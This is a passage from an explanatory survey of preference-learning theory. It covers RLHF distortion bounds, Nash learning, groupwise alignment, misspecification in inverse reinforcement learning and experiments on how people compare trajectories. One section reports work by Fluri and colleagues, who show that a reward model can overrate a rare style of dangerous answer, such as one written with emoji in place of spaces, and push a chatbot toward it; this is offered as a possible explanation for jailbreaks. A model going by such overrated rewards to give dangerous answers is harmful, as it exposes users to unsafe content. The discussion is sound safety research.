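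On this scale, β is the log-odds of choosing a response worth 1 over a response worth 0. Dividing the values in the 60/40 example by 6 gives β = 6. The majority then values A at 0.5 and B at 0, and the minority values A at 0 and B at 1. The averages are 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, so choosing A loses a factor of 1.33 in average value. This factor depends partly on where zero is, which comparisons don't determine. If the majority valued A at 1 and B at 0.5, they would give the same answers, but the factor would be 1.17.

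Economists and computer scientists had previously studied distortion for voters who never make errors. Gölz and colleagues recount that the Borda rule has infinite distortion in that setting, and that even for the best randomized rules, distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options. An error-free voter who barely prefers one option votes exactly like one who strongly prefers it. A Boltzmann-rational voter with a weak preference chooses almost at random, so weak preferences mostly cancel out in a large population, while strong ones don't. The win rates then contain some information about how strong people's preferences are, and Gölz and colleagues get bounds on distortion that don't depend on the number of options.

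To derive the bounds, they trap the choice curve between two straight lines. If a person values one response more than another by d, the probability of choosing it exceeds ½ by at most βd/4, the tangent to the curve at zero, and by at least d(σ(β) − ½), the chord from 0 to 1. The ratio of the two slopes is

$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta/4}{\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12} = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

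If the choice curve were a straight line, this ratio would be 1 and the win rates would reveal differences in average value exactly.

No method that gets one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below D(β) when there are many responses. The proof uses a population in which every comparison is an even split. For β = 5, about 20% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80% value it at 0 and all others at 0.1. The special response has an average value of 0.199, and each of the others has an average value of 0.080. A learner given only even splits can't do better than guess which response is special, so with many responses its distortion is nearly 2.5. Weakening the majority's preference further, and shrinking the minority to keep the splits even, brings the distortion up to D(5) = 2.53.

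### Nash learning and RLHF

One method achieves this limit. Nash learning from human feedback doesn't fit a reward function. It treats the win rates as the payoffs of a game between two policies and looks for a policy π that no other permitted policy beats on average. In particular, the policy π* with the highest average value doesn't beat it. Writing U for average value and applying the two straight lines to each person's choice gives

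$$0 \le P(\pi \succ \pi^*) - \tfrac12 \le \frac{\beta}{4}\,U(\pi) - \big(\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12\big)\,U(\pi^*)$$

Rearranging gives U(π*)/U(π) ≤ D(β). Nash learning can still miss the best policy. In the 60/40 example it chooses A, as RLHF does, because A wins 57% of the time.

For RLHF without a limit on how far the policy can move, Gölz and colleagues apply the straight lines twice and get an upper bound of D(β)²:

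| β | Odds of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99 to 1 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large β, the worst case for RLHF is at least about β, twice the figure for Nash learning. The true value lies between this lower bound and the upper bound. Gölz and colleagues consider 2.34 quite reasonable for a worst case.

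The same results apply to Chatbot Arena, which also fits one Bradley–Terry model to votes from people with different needs. The top-ranked model could give users much less value on average than a lower-ranked one. The bound also no longer holds if the site doesn't pick the two models in a comparison independently, and Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

### Why a larger β makes things worse

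The guarantees get worse as people get better at choosing. The table shows how far the choice probability moves from an even split for someone who values one response over another by the full 1 unit, and for someone who prefers the other response by 0.1.

| β | Gap of 1 | Gap of 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 points | 2.5 points | 9.3 |
| 5 | 49.3 points | 12.2 points | 4.0 |
| 50 | 50.0 points | 49.3 points | 1.01 |

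At β = 1, the person who cares ten times as much has about nine times the influence, so the win rates nearly add up people's values. At β = 50, the two people have effectively equal influence. The 60/40 example likewise depends on β. On its original scale, B would win most answers for any β below 0.44, and RLHF would choose correctly.

A single evaluator's errors were also informative, and with enough answers the learner could invert the formula at any finite β. A mixture of logistic curves has no such inverse. Halpern and colleagues note that many pipelines also reduce the answers for each pair to a majority verdict before fitting the reward model, which removes whatever the learner could have inferred from the error rates about how much people care.

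In the lower bounds, Boltzmann rationality is a favourable assumption, as it was for the evaluator with a partial view. Some of the loss is unavoidable even if each individual's choices are ideal. The upper bounds depend on the assumption. If errors didn't reflect the size of the gap in value between two responses, these bounds would be infinite or would grow with the number of responses. They also require the same β for everyone, so they don't directly cover people who differ in reliability.

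### The exponential loss and a reply

RLHF normally keeps the policy close to a reference policy, and in that setting Gölz and colleagues found a much larger loss, which can grow exponentially with β. Their construction has three responses. With β = 10 it could look like this:

| Response | Value to 4,999 people in 5,000 | Value to 1 person in 5,000 | Average value | Win rate against Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
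| X | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.2 in 10,000 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 | 2.5 in 10,000 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.9998 | – |

X and Y both lose to Z almost every time, but Y loses slightly less often because its few supporters always choose it. Suppose nearly all sampled responses are Z, and X and Y each make up one in 100,000. The fit then depends almost entirely on comparisons with Z, so Y gets a higher reward than X, even though most people prefer X to Y.

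This matters only when the policy can't choose Z. Suppose the reference policy produces X half the time, Y half the time and Z almost never. The limit on KL divergence then lets the new policy shift between X and Y but not to Z. RLHF chooses Y, which has an average value of 0.0002, over X, which has an average value of 0.1, and so loses a factor of 500. Nash learning avoids this because it compares X and Y directly. Its guarantee of D(β) holds for every reference policy and every limit on the divergence.

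The example requires a strange situation in which people compare responses that the system would hardly ever produce. Gölz and colleagues acknowledged this and left open what happens when the comparisons come from the reference policy. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, who also worked on the earlier paper, answered the question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026). They analysed RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme rewards before the policy is trained on them, and attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch between the source of the comparisons and the reference policy. In a representative regime, they show that distortion grows in proportion to βB, up to logarithmic factors, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities under the reference policy and in the comparison data. In the example above, the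 reference policy produces X 50,000 times as often as the comparison data does, so B is at least 10.8.

Without a mismatch, the distortion of RLHF is at most a constant times β, and no method can do better by more than a constant factor. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, state that this bound holds when both responses in each pair come independently from the reference policy, β is at least 1, and the reward model has unlimited comparisons. They add that the bound grows with β at the same rate as the bound for Nash learning, but doesn't establish the same exact factor. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that diverse preferences alone don't usually break RLHF, and that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

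This reply seems right about the exponential loss, and developers can act on it by collecting comparisons of responses from the model they are about to train. But it doesn't resolve the 60/40 example, where RLHF still chooses A even when the data match the reference policy perfectly.

### Different responses for different groups

All these bounds apply to a single policy that treats everyone alike. A chatbot with user accounts often has information about the user. If that information distinguished the two groups in the 60/40 example, the chatbot could give A to the majority and B to the minority. The average value would then be 0.7 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.4 for the best single response.

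In October 2026, Brodkey and colleagues turned this idea into a guarantee. Their algorithm, groupwise learning from human feedback, uses one comparison per person and a list of groups that the developer names in advance. The groups may overlap, which makes the problem hard because someone who is both young and an expert belongs to two groups but can receive only one response. The algorithm keeps a separate policy for each group and mixes the policies of all the groups a person belongs to. With enough data, each group's distortion, measured against the best single policy for that group, is at most about D(β). The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though small groups need more data. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response and the policy is allowed to change enough to give it to them, the group's distortion approaches 1.

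Brodkey and colleagues prove that, for any pattern of choices, no fixed policy beats theirs by much within any of the groups. They need Boltzmann rationality only for the last step, which uses its logistic formula to convert win rates into average value.

An experiment tested the groupwise algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using the ratings as true values and simulating each person's comparison. When the simulated choices followed the ratings without error, distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so learning one policy for everyone was worse for some groups than random serving. At β = 4, the figures were 1.09 for the groupwise algorithm and 1.27 for Nash learning. With error-free choices, D(β) is infinite, so the theory gives no guarantee. The measured losses were still small, which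 suggests that populations like the ones in the lower-bound proofs are uncommon, at least among coffee drinkers. Because the comparisons were simulated, the experiment can't show whether people's choices between coffees follow the logistic formula.

### A reward model that is right on average

Oko and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons. A real reward model still has some small error after training, which developers measure on responses like those in the training data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a low average error guarantees a good policy. They call it an error-regret mismatch when a reward model has low error on the training distribution but the policy trained on it has high regret, meaning a true return far below the best achievable.

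They show that if the data gives every possible action some probability, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But the required error shrinks with the probability of the rarest action, and a language model has so many possible responses that the rarest must have a tiny probability. They also prove that, for any error level fixed in advance, many realistic data distributions allow regret to be high even when the error is that low.

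The construction relies on answers that hardly ever appear in the data. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri describes a chatbot that learns to refuse dangerous requests. A dangerous answer can be written in countless styles, for example in different languages or with a cat emoji in place of every space, so at least one style will be very rare in the training data. A reward model could mistakenly give that style a huge reward, and its average error would barely change. Because policy training maximizes reward, it would then push the chatbot toward dangerous answers in that style.

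A KL penalty discourages the policy from giving such an answer, but not enough to prevent it. Suppose the reference policy gives one dangerous answer with probability one in a million, and all its other answers are acceptable and equally good. The dangerous answer's true value is 5 units lower, β = 1, and the penalty weight is 1. By the earlier formula for the best KL-regularised policy, the reward model would have to score the dangerous answer 18.4 units above the rest for its probability to reach 99%. That error would raise the average loss by only about 0.00004, from 0.693, because only two comparisons in a million include the dangerous answer.

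If the answer were ten times rarer, the necessary score would rise only from 18.4 to 20.7, while the effect on the average loss would fall by almost 90%. So as the answer gets rarer, the mistake becomes harder to notice much faster than the answer becomes harder to reach. Doubling the penalty weight would double the necessary score, but the average loss would still rise by less than 0.0001. Fluri and colleagues prove a general version for RLHF. It applies when every prompt has at least one bad answer that the reference policy gives with a low enough probability, and they expect real language models to meet this condition.

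In that theorem, people choose by the Bradley–Terry model and the compared answers come from the reference policy, so neither the annotators nor a mismatch of the kind Oko and colleagues studied causes the failure. If people saw the dangerous answer, they would reject it 99.3% of the time, and a few such comparisons would expose the mistake. But a dataset of 100,000 comparisons has only an 18% chance of including it. The paper's more general theorems don't involve a model of human choice, since they start from the error in the learned reward. Assuming the Bradley–Terry model in the RLHF version mainly rules out the objection that better annotators would solve the problem.

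Sampling different answers doesn't always solve the problem either. If there are a million harmful styles that don't overlap, at least one of them must make up no more than a millionth of the data, however the developer collects it. Fluri and colleagues prove that when there are enough such alternatives, no data distribution is safe. In the example above, clipping the learned rewards so that they differ by at most 5 units would keep the dangerous answer's probability below about 1 in 6,700. Many overrated answers could still add up to a substantial risk.

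Fluri stresses that these are worst-case results. A data distribution counts as unsafe if any bad reward model fits it well enough, including one that no training run would ever produce. A neural network that has learned to penalise dangerous answers in English may well penalise them in other styles too, and Fluri expects deep learning to do better than the worst case, as it does elsewhere. Fluri calls the results weak evidence that current alignment techniques aren't mature enough for high-stakes uses and offers them as a possible explanation for jailbreaks. Testing that explanation would require checking whether the reward model overrates the answers that jailbreaks produce and whether those answers were rare in its training data.

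## Theorems and simulations in which the person departs from the model

The proofs in the last two sections assumed that people choose Boltzmann-rationally or make no errors. In this section, the person chooses in some other way while the learner still applies the logistic formula. The harm depends largely on whether the departure changes the order of the inferred returns or only the distances between them.

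### A person who sometimes answers at random

Suppose a person with β = 1 is comparing the trajectories with returns A = 3, B = 2 and C = 0, but is tired and answers 5% of questions by flipping a coin. If the Boltzmann formula gives the better option probability p, this person chooses it with probability 0.95p + 0.025.

| Comparison | True gap | Probability without coin flips | Probability with coin flips | Inferred gap |
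|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.731 | 0.720 | 0.94 |
| B over C | 2 | 0.881 | 0.862 | 1.83 |
| A over C | 3 | 0.953 | 0.930 | 2.59 |

The order of the returns stays the same, because coin flips pull every probability towards one half but never past it. The gaps between the returns are no longer consistent, since 0.94 and 1.83 sum to 2.77, not 2.59. No set of returns fits all three gaps. If the learner queries each pair equally often, it estimates compromise returns of about 2.69, 1.78 and 0.

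This has little effect because B still lies about two-thirds of the way from C to A, so the learner will judge most gambles between them correctly. A policy trained with a KL penalty of weight 1, from a reference policy that gives the three equal probability, would produce A 68% of the time instead of 70.5%. A system that only returns the highest-scoring of several responses would choose just as well, which is Sun and colleagues' argument for reward models that merely preserve order.

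The learner underestimates large gaps more. This person picks even a very bad option at least 2.5% of the time, so the inferred gap can never exceed ln(0.975/0.025), or 3.66. Suppose A is 1 unit better than B, C is 10 units worse than B, and the learner has comparisons only of A with B and B with C. It must then choose between a sure B and a gamble that gives A with probability 0.85 and C with probability 0.15. The learner estimates an average gain of 0.80 and an average loss of 0.55, so it takes the gamble. The true average gain is 0.85 and the true average loss is 1.5, so the sure B is the better choice.

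If the person chooses by coin flip 5% of the time, a learner given this rate can correct for the flips by subtracting 0.025 from each choice probability and dividing by 0.95. The correction in Christiano and colleagues' system uses a rate of 10%, so it would overcorrect here, turning true gaps of 1, 2 and 3 into estimates of 1.07, 2.22 and 3.78. It would estimate any true gap above about 3.6 as infinite, because the person would choose the better option more than 95% of the time, and 95% is the maximum its formula allows.

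### Which departures a learner from demonstrations tolerates

Most theorems about departures from the model concern inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner infers a reward function from a person's actions instead of from comparisons. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which departures are harmless. Their Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β Q\*(s, a)), where Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards. The learner has unlimited data on the demonstrator's behaviour and finds a reward function that reproduces that behaviour under its assumed model.

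The answer depends on what the developer wants from the learned reward:

- If it only has to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, the learner can cope with any demonstrator who gives every action some chance and takes the best actions most often.
- If it has to rank all policies correctly, the only harmless departure is a wrong β. The true β may even vary with what the person wants, but nothing else about the model may be wrong.

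A demonstrator who acts at random 5% of the time meets the weaker condition but fails the stronger one, except in trivial environments. Skalse and Abate also show that a learner that assumes error-free demonstrators tolerates no departure from that assumption under either condition. This is a decent argument for using Boltzmann rationality, even as an approximation.

Demonstrations reveal the best policy here, while comparisons led the learner into a bad gamble, because a demonstrator weighs the chances when choosing. A demonstrator facing that gamble would usually take the sure B, and the learner only has to observe that choice. An annotator compares outcomes that have already happened, so the learner has to weigh the chances itself, and for that it needs to know how far apart the outcomes are in value.

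The lemma behind these theorems applies to any kind of data. A departure is harmless exactly when the person behaves like someone who follows the model with a different reward function that is equivalent for the developer's purpose. For comparisons, a wrong β is therefore harmless, and so is ignoring luck. If an action earns 4 half the time and nothing otherwise, a person who ignores luck might credit the robot with 2 every time. This leaves every policy's expected return unchanged, so the learner still ranks the policies correctly.

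The lemma assumes that some reward function reproduces the data, so it doesn't cover the coin-flipping annotator. Demonstrations almost always meet this condition, since any behaviour that gives every action a nonzero probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward. Comparisons often don't, because the reward gap between options A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. A developer can therefore detect some departures from the model in comparison data that would stay hidden in demonstrations.

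Another advantage of comparisons is that the developer chooses the alternatives, so the learner knows what they were. A learner from demonstrations must guess which alternatives the person had in mind, and Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan in which a wrong guess was sometimes catastrophic.

### Small errors about time and chance

A learner from demonstrations also has to assume a discount factor γ and the probabilities with which actions lead to new states. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines what happens when these assumptions are slightly wrong. It uses a distance between reward functions that runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1. If the learner's γ differs at all from the demonstrator's, or its transition probabilities contain any error, the learned reward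 cannot be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the demonstrator's. Skalse and Abate describe rewards that far apart as nearly orthogonal.

The robot with the cup shows how this can happen. The true rewards are the same as before, and the robot can now also leave the cup alone, which earns 0. The demonstrator has γ = 0.9, so lifting is worth 1.8 more than leaving the cup, and placing is worth 2 more than dropping. A learner that assumes γ = 0.91 could explain this behaviour with the following rewards:

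| Step | True reward | A reward that fits equally well if γ = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0 | −910.02 |
| Place | 2 | 1,002 |
| Drop | 0 | 1,000 |

Under γ = 0.91, the total discounted reward for lifting and placing the cup is −910.02 + 0.91 × 1,002 = 1.8, as required. Under the person's real discount factor, it is −8.22, so the best policy for the learned reward is to leave the cup alone.

A sensible learner would not choose these numbers, because rewards of −0.02, 2 and 0 fit just as well and are almost right. The theorem is so severe because it covers every reward function that fits, including ones with very large terms that cancel. Skalse and Abate note that a developer might avoid some of the negative results by restricting the permitted rewards, though the true reward would then have to be among them.

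The danger is smaller for comparisons. Comparing whole episodes leaves nearly the same loophole, because the huge rewards cancel over an episode, but comparing the single step of lifting with doing nothing would immediately reveal the −910. The choice formula for comparisons contains no transition probabilities, because the person judges a trajectory that has already happened, and there is no discounting when a chatbot gives a single reply. These theorems are therefore a serious warning about learning from demonstrations but a weak one about RLHF for chatbots. Assistants that act over many steps fall somewhere in between.

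Skalse and Abate also prove that an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can make the learner infer the opposite of the true reward. This holds for every model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward, including Boltzmann rationality. The proof uses rewards so small that the person is nearly indifferent between the options. With β = 1, someone who values A only 0.01 more than B picks A 50.25% of the time, and a bias of half a percentage point towards B reverses the inferred order. Because the distance between reward functions ignores scale, this counts as the largest possible error, although the learner loses only 0.01 units of reward by acting on it. In their longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate accept that such small rewards are unlikely in practice.

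Hong, Bhatia and Dragan had also found that small, carefully chosen biases could cause large errors, but, more reassuringly, they proved that under certain conditions the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the Euclidean distance between two lists of rewards. By that measure, a tiny reward function and its negative are close, even though they rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate add that the bound needs a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack, and that many of the results also need strong log-concavity, a technical condition whose realism Hong and colleagues left open. The objection about distance is fair, but a measure that rates a loss of 0.01 units as a disaster exaggerates small errors.

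### Four responses instead of two

Coin flips don't change the ranking of the options, but Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, constructed a case in which a small change to the question reverses it. They sampled answers to the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" from GPT-3.5, which tended to be concise, and from GPT-4, which tended to give more information. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators. For each query, the researchers told it either that it wanted a concise answer (30% of the time) or that it wanted to learn more (70%), and asked it to pick its favourite response. It chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time, whether it saw two responses or four.

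They trained a reward model on 800 queries of each kind and tested it on 1,000 pairs. After training on pairs, it picked the preferred response about 70% of the time. After training on queries with one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, it did worse than chance, because it tended to score GPT-3.5's responses higher than GPT-4's.

The arithmetic is short. Let d be the reward of a concise response minus the reward of an informative one. For a query with one concise response and three equally good informative ones, the formula gives

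$$\frac{e^{d}}{e^{d} + 3} = 0.3, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.7} \approx 0.25$$

When the concise response is chosen 30% of the time from a set that also contains three informative ones, the learner infers that it is better, because four equally good responses would each be chosen 25% of the time. When it is chosen 30% of the time against a single informative response, the learner infers that it is worse, with d = ln(0.3/0.7), or −0.85. This is the red-bus problem again, caused by the independence axiom, with the three informative responses in place of the buses.

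Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each four-way choice into several pairwise ones might be more robust, though they warn that it could have other flaws. The obvious conversion, in which the chosen response beats each of the others, fails here. Choosing the concise response gives it three wins over informative responses, but choosing an informative response gives it only one win over the concise one. Over 100 queries, concise responses would win 90 comparisons with informative responses and lose 70, which gives the same d of 0.25. Asking annotators to rank all four responses would work, because everyone who wants information would place all three informative responses above the concise one. The informative responses would then win 210 of these comparisons and lose 90.

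Xu and colleagues also prove a general result for a population with two types of people, each indifferent among all the responses of the kind they like. Suppose the base model produces the first kind of response with probability ζ, and each query shows n responses sampled from that model, with n at least 3. As the data grow and the KL penalty loses its influence, the trained policy stops producing the first kind whenever the share of people who like it is below

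$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^{n}}{1 - \zeta^{n} - (1-\zeta)^{n}}$$

For n = 2 this expression equals one half, which is majority rule. If the base model gives informative answers 75% of the time and each query shows four responses, the threshold is 64%, so informative answers would vanish even if 60% of people preferred them. As n grows, the threshold approaches ζ. The threshold is also higher for kinds of answers that the base model already gives more often.

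Standard RLHF mostly avoids this failure by restricting queries to pairs. But the trained policy can still depend on third options, as the results on the Borda count showed. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) demonstrates this in a simulation. An RLHF policy trained on preferences between two options, R and B, almost never produced R, because the majority preferred B. When the data also included a third option, G, the policy gave almost all its probability to R. A method based on maximal lotteries, a voting rule closely related to Nash learning, produced a policy close to always choosing B in both cases.

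### Simulated annotators

In simulations, researchers can give an annotator a chosen flaw and see how it affects learning. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) describes the best-known set of these simulations, the B-Pref benchmark, which Kimin Lee and colleagues released in 2021. Its simulated annotators make mistakes, skip pairs of trajectories that are very similar or very different, or give more weight to what they saw last.

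These flaws should do very different amounts of harm. Reversing 2.5% of answers has the same effect as answering 5% at random, so such mistakes shrink the gaps between options but keep their order. Skipped pairs reduce the data, but they don't bias the remaining answers unless the decision to skip depends on which option the person would have chosen. Short-sightedness can reverse the order. Suppose one clip earns 3 and then 0, and another earns 0 and then 2. A person who gives the earlier step half weight values them at 1.5 and 2 and tends to prefer the worse clip, however many times the learner asks.

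Lindner and El-Assady report that current methods perform much worse when their assumptions about people are wrong. They call B-Pref a promising step but object that the flaws it simulates don't come from research on cognitive biases and that it uses no human data. A benchmark like this can show which flaws would hurt a learner if people had them, but not whether people have them.

Ghosal and colleagues tested a modest fix, estimating β from data instead of assuming β = 1. They gave a simulated person four known reward functions to pursue, asked for feedback five times on each, and chose the β that best fit the feedback. The learner then used this β to infer an unknown reward function from five more pieces of feedback. The tasks were small grid worlds with 1,000 candidate reward functions, and the feedback was demonstrations, comparisons or decisions about when to stop the robot.

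When the simulated person was Boltzmann-rational but very noisy, the fitted β gave much better results than the default, and nearly as good as the true β. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, and Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side. For example, if a learner has to decide whether A is one unit better or one unit worse than B, a single answer for B multiplies the odds that B is better by e^β, which is 148 if the learner assumes β = 5 and 1.6 if it assumes 0.5. A person whose true β is 0.5 picks the worse option 38% of the time, so a learner that assumes 5 will often become nearly certain that the worse option is better.

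This appears to contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem that a wrong β is harmless, but the two learners differ. Skalse and Abate's learner has unlimited data and can absorb the error by rescaling the reward, while Ghosal and colleagues' had five answers and a fixed list of candidates. RLHF has far more than five answers in total, but usually only one per pair, so it isn't obvious which case it resembles more.

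The simulations also included people with systematic biases, who chose by the Boltzmann formula but from a distorted estimate of value. With demonstrations, fitting β helped when the person was short-sighted or attended only to the most intense moments. It didn't help when the person was too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen next. In many cases, a learner that knew the true bias did much better than one that didn't, whether or not β was fitted. With one severe form of short-sightedness, the learner with a fitted β did worse than one that knew the bias, even though its model reproduced the person's behaviour almost perfectly. Many different rewards explained that behaviour equally well, so a close fit is poor evidence that the learner has found the right values.

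In a user study, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The controls were deliberately slippery to make the demonstrations hard. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was largest when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request, because a learner that assumes demonstrations are more reliable than they are keeps requesting them. In the simulations, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when the person's choices were very noisy, even with the same β for both.

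The method's main weakness is the calibration step. A developer can tell someone to steer a robot towards the blue squares, but would find it much harder to give them a known set of values for judging essays. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead estimate β and the reward together from ordinary data.

### Learning the errors along with the values

A more ambitious learner would infer both the person's values and their whole way of choosing. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone isn't enough to do this. In Skalse and Abate's summary, a learner that looks for the simplest joint explanation of the values and the errors will always face degenerate solutions.

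In the running example, a person with β = 1 and returns of 3, 2 and 0 for A, B and C chooses A over B 73.1% of the time. So does a person with β = −1 and returns of −3, −2 and 0, who tends to pick the option they like less. The two answer every question with the same probabilities, but the first would want the system to produce A and the second would want C. A third person might value all three equally and have a habit of answering this way. More data can't distinguish these people, and none of the three explanations is much more complicated than the others.

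Everybody rejects the person with β = −1, but for reasons that don't come from the choices. The Boltzmann model rules them out by assuming that β is positive. So the theorem leaves open the possibility of learning values from behaviour, but shows that doing so requires some assumption about how people err that comes from outside the data, whether from psychology, calibration tasks or common sense.

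In simulations by Chan, Critch and Dragan, a person with known biases often revealed more about the reward than a perfectly rational one. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues also found that assuming the wrong bias can cause large errors, which shrink as the assumed model gets closer to the truth. These findings are compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because the learner was given the person's biases. The practical dispute is over how accurately anyone can specify those biases. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data, inferring biases and rewards in separate steps, but ran into significant practical difficulties.

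For comparisons, a small outside assumption can be enough to recover the gaps. Suppose a developer assumes that the person answers by coin flip at some fixed but unknown rate and otherwise follows the logistic formula. The developer then has to infer two gaps and one rate from the observed probabilities of 0.720, 0.862 and 0.930. Only a rate of 5% makes the corrected gaps add up, and the two gaps are then exactly 1 and 2. But the uncorrected log-odds fail to add up by only 0.19, and the developer would need about 3,300 answers to each of the three questions for that discrepancy to reach two standard errors.

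The same three figures also fit a person who never flips coins but whose β is 7% lower for A versus C than for the other two pairs. Three trajectories aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. With a fourth, the coin-flip theory would have to fit six comparisons using only three gaps and one coin-flip rate, so the data could contradict it.

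## Experiments on how people compare trajectories

To test whether people choose by summed reward, a researcher has to know what each trajectory is worth to them. Knox and colleagues therefore invented a game, taught participants its rewards, and asked them to compare short clips of play. The participants cared about both the rewards collected during a clip and how good the player's position was at the end.

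### A delivery game

In the game, a van drives around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination gives a reward of 50, hitting a sheep gives −50, and either ends the game. Every other move gives −1, or −2 on brick. Driving onto a coin adds 1 to that, and a roadblock subtracts 1. Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, explained the rewards as dollars, and let them drive on practice maps. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers discarded "can't tell" answers and excluded anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

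The usual model adds up the rewards within each clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a clip by its regret, meaning how much its decisions lose compared with the best ones available. When nothing in the environment is random,

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{reward in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where V* is the largest total reward obtainable from a given state onwards.

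Suppose the van is ten moves from its destination on ordinary road. Its best option is to drive straight there, earning −1 on each of the first nine moves and +50 on the tenth, so V* is 41. One clip shows three moves towards the destination. The other shows three moves away from it, ending on a coin.

| | Towards the destination | Away, with a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip | −3 | −2 |
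| Best reward available afterwards | 44 | 38 |
| Total | 41 | 36 |
| Regret | 0 | 5 |

At β = 1, a person who compares summed rewards picks the clip with the coin 73.1% of the time. A person who compares regret picks the other clip 99.3% of the time, because the detour adds six moves and the coin makes up for only one of them.

The regret model changes only the input to the logistic curve. Since both models assume that people's error rates follow this curve, comparing the models can't test that assumption.

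Knox and colleagues fitted a scale for each model, which serves as β, and measured the cross-entropy loss on answers they had held back. The loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the summed-reward model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people actually gave. The regret model did better, but neither model predicts these people very well, and we can't tell from the losses how much of the remaining error is unpredictable noise.

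A second, more direct test compared choices among pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward. People still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3, even though Knox and colleagues had designed the game so that the best route was hard to work out from most positions.

The choice of model mattered most when data were scarce. Knox and colleagues split the answers into training sets and used each model to learn a reward function. With roughly 20 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model, but with 180 or more, both always did. However, the researchers had chosen some of the pairs to help the summed-reward model. Without those pairs, it did worse than random driving.

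### Two results that seem to conflict

Knox and colleagues also prove that choices based on summed reward can fail to identify the reward function, even with unlimited data. Skalse and colleagues proved that such choices can reveal it. Both are right, because they assume different things:

| | Proofs that the reward is recoverable | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | follow the logistic formula, with known β | none |
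| Length of the clips | any, including an empty clip | equal within each pair, in a task that can end sooner or later |
| Discount factor | known | unknown, with clips of one step |

Each row is a separate counterexample, so any one of these conditions is enough to make recovery fail. The middle row covers the earlier grid world, where adding a constant to every step's reward reversed the best policy.

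The regret model avoids all three problems. A clip made up entirely of best actions has zero regret and beats every clip that contains a mistake, so even an error-free person's choices reveal the best policy. When chance is involved, regret depends on an action's expected value instead of its outcome. In the earlier choice between a safe action worth 0 and an even gamble between winning 11 and losing 10, an error-free person who judges by regret prefers a clip of the gamble to the safe clip even if the gamble lost. If the win were only 9, they would prefer the safe clip even if the gamble won.

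This guarantee requires the person to recognise the best action in every state, and a developer who had such a person might have little need for reinforcement learning.

### Mistaking beliefs for goals

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) argues that the regret model goes wrong when people misunderstand the environment. In its example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right side of a grid as quickly as possible. The person wrongly believes the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. They therefore prefer a clip in which the robot heads for the left edge.

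A learner that has the true map, and assumes that the person knows it too, can explain this choice only by inferring a large reward at the left edge. The robot will then go there, although the person never valued reaching the left edge for its own sake.

Marklund and Van Roy propose the bootstrapped return instead. It adds the reward in the clip to V(end), the person's estimate of the reward that will follow the clip. This estimate can be wrong. The choice formula is again logistic. The learner fits the reward function and V together, then plans with the reward function and the correct map.

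The learner can separate the two because clips that end in the same place share the same V. If the person compares a one-move route and a three-move route to the left edge, the value they expect from the left edge cancels out, and their answer depends only on the penalties for the moves.

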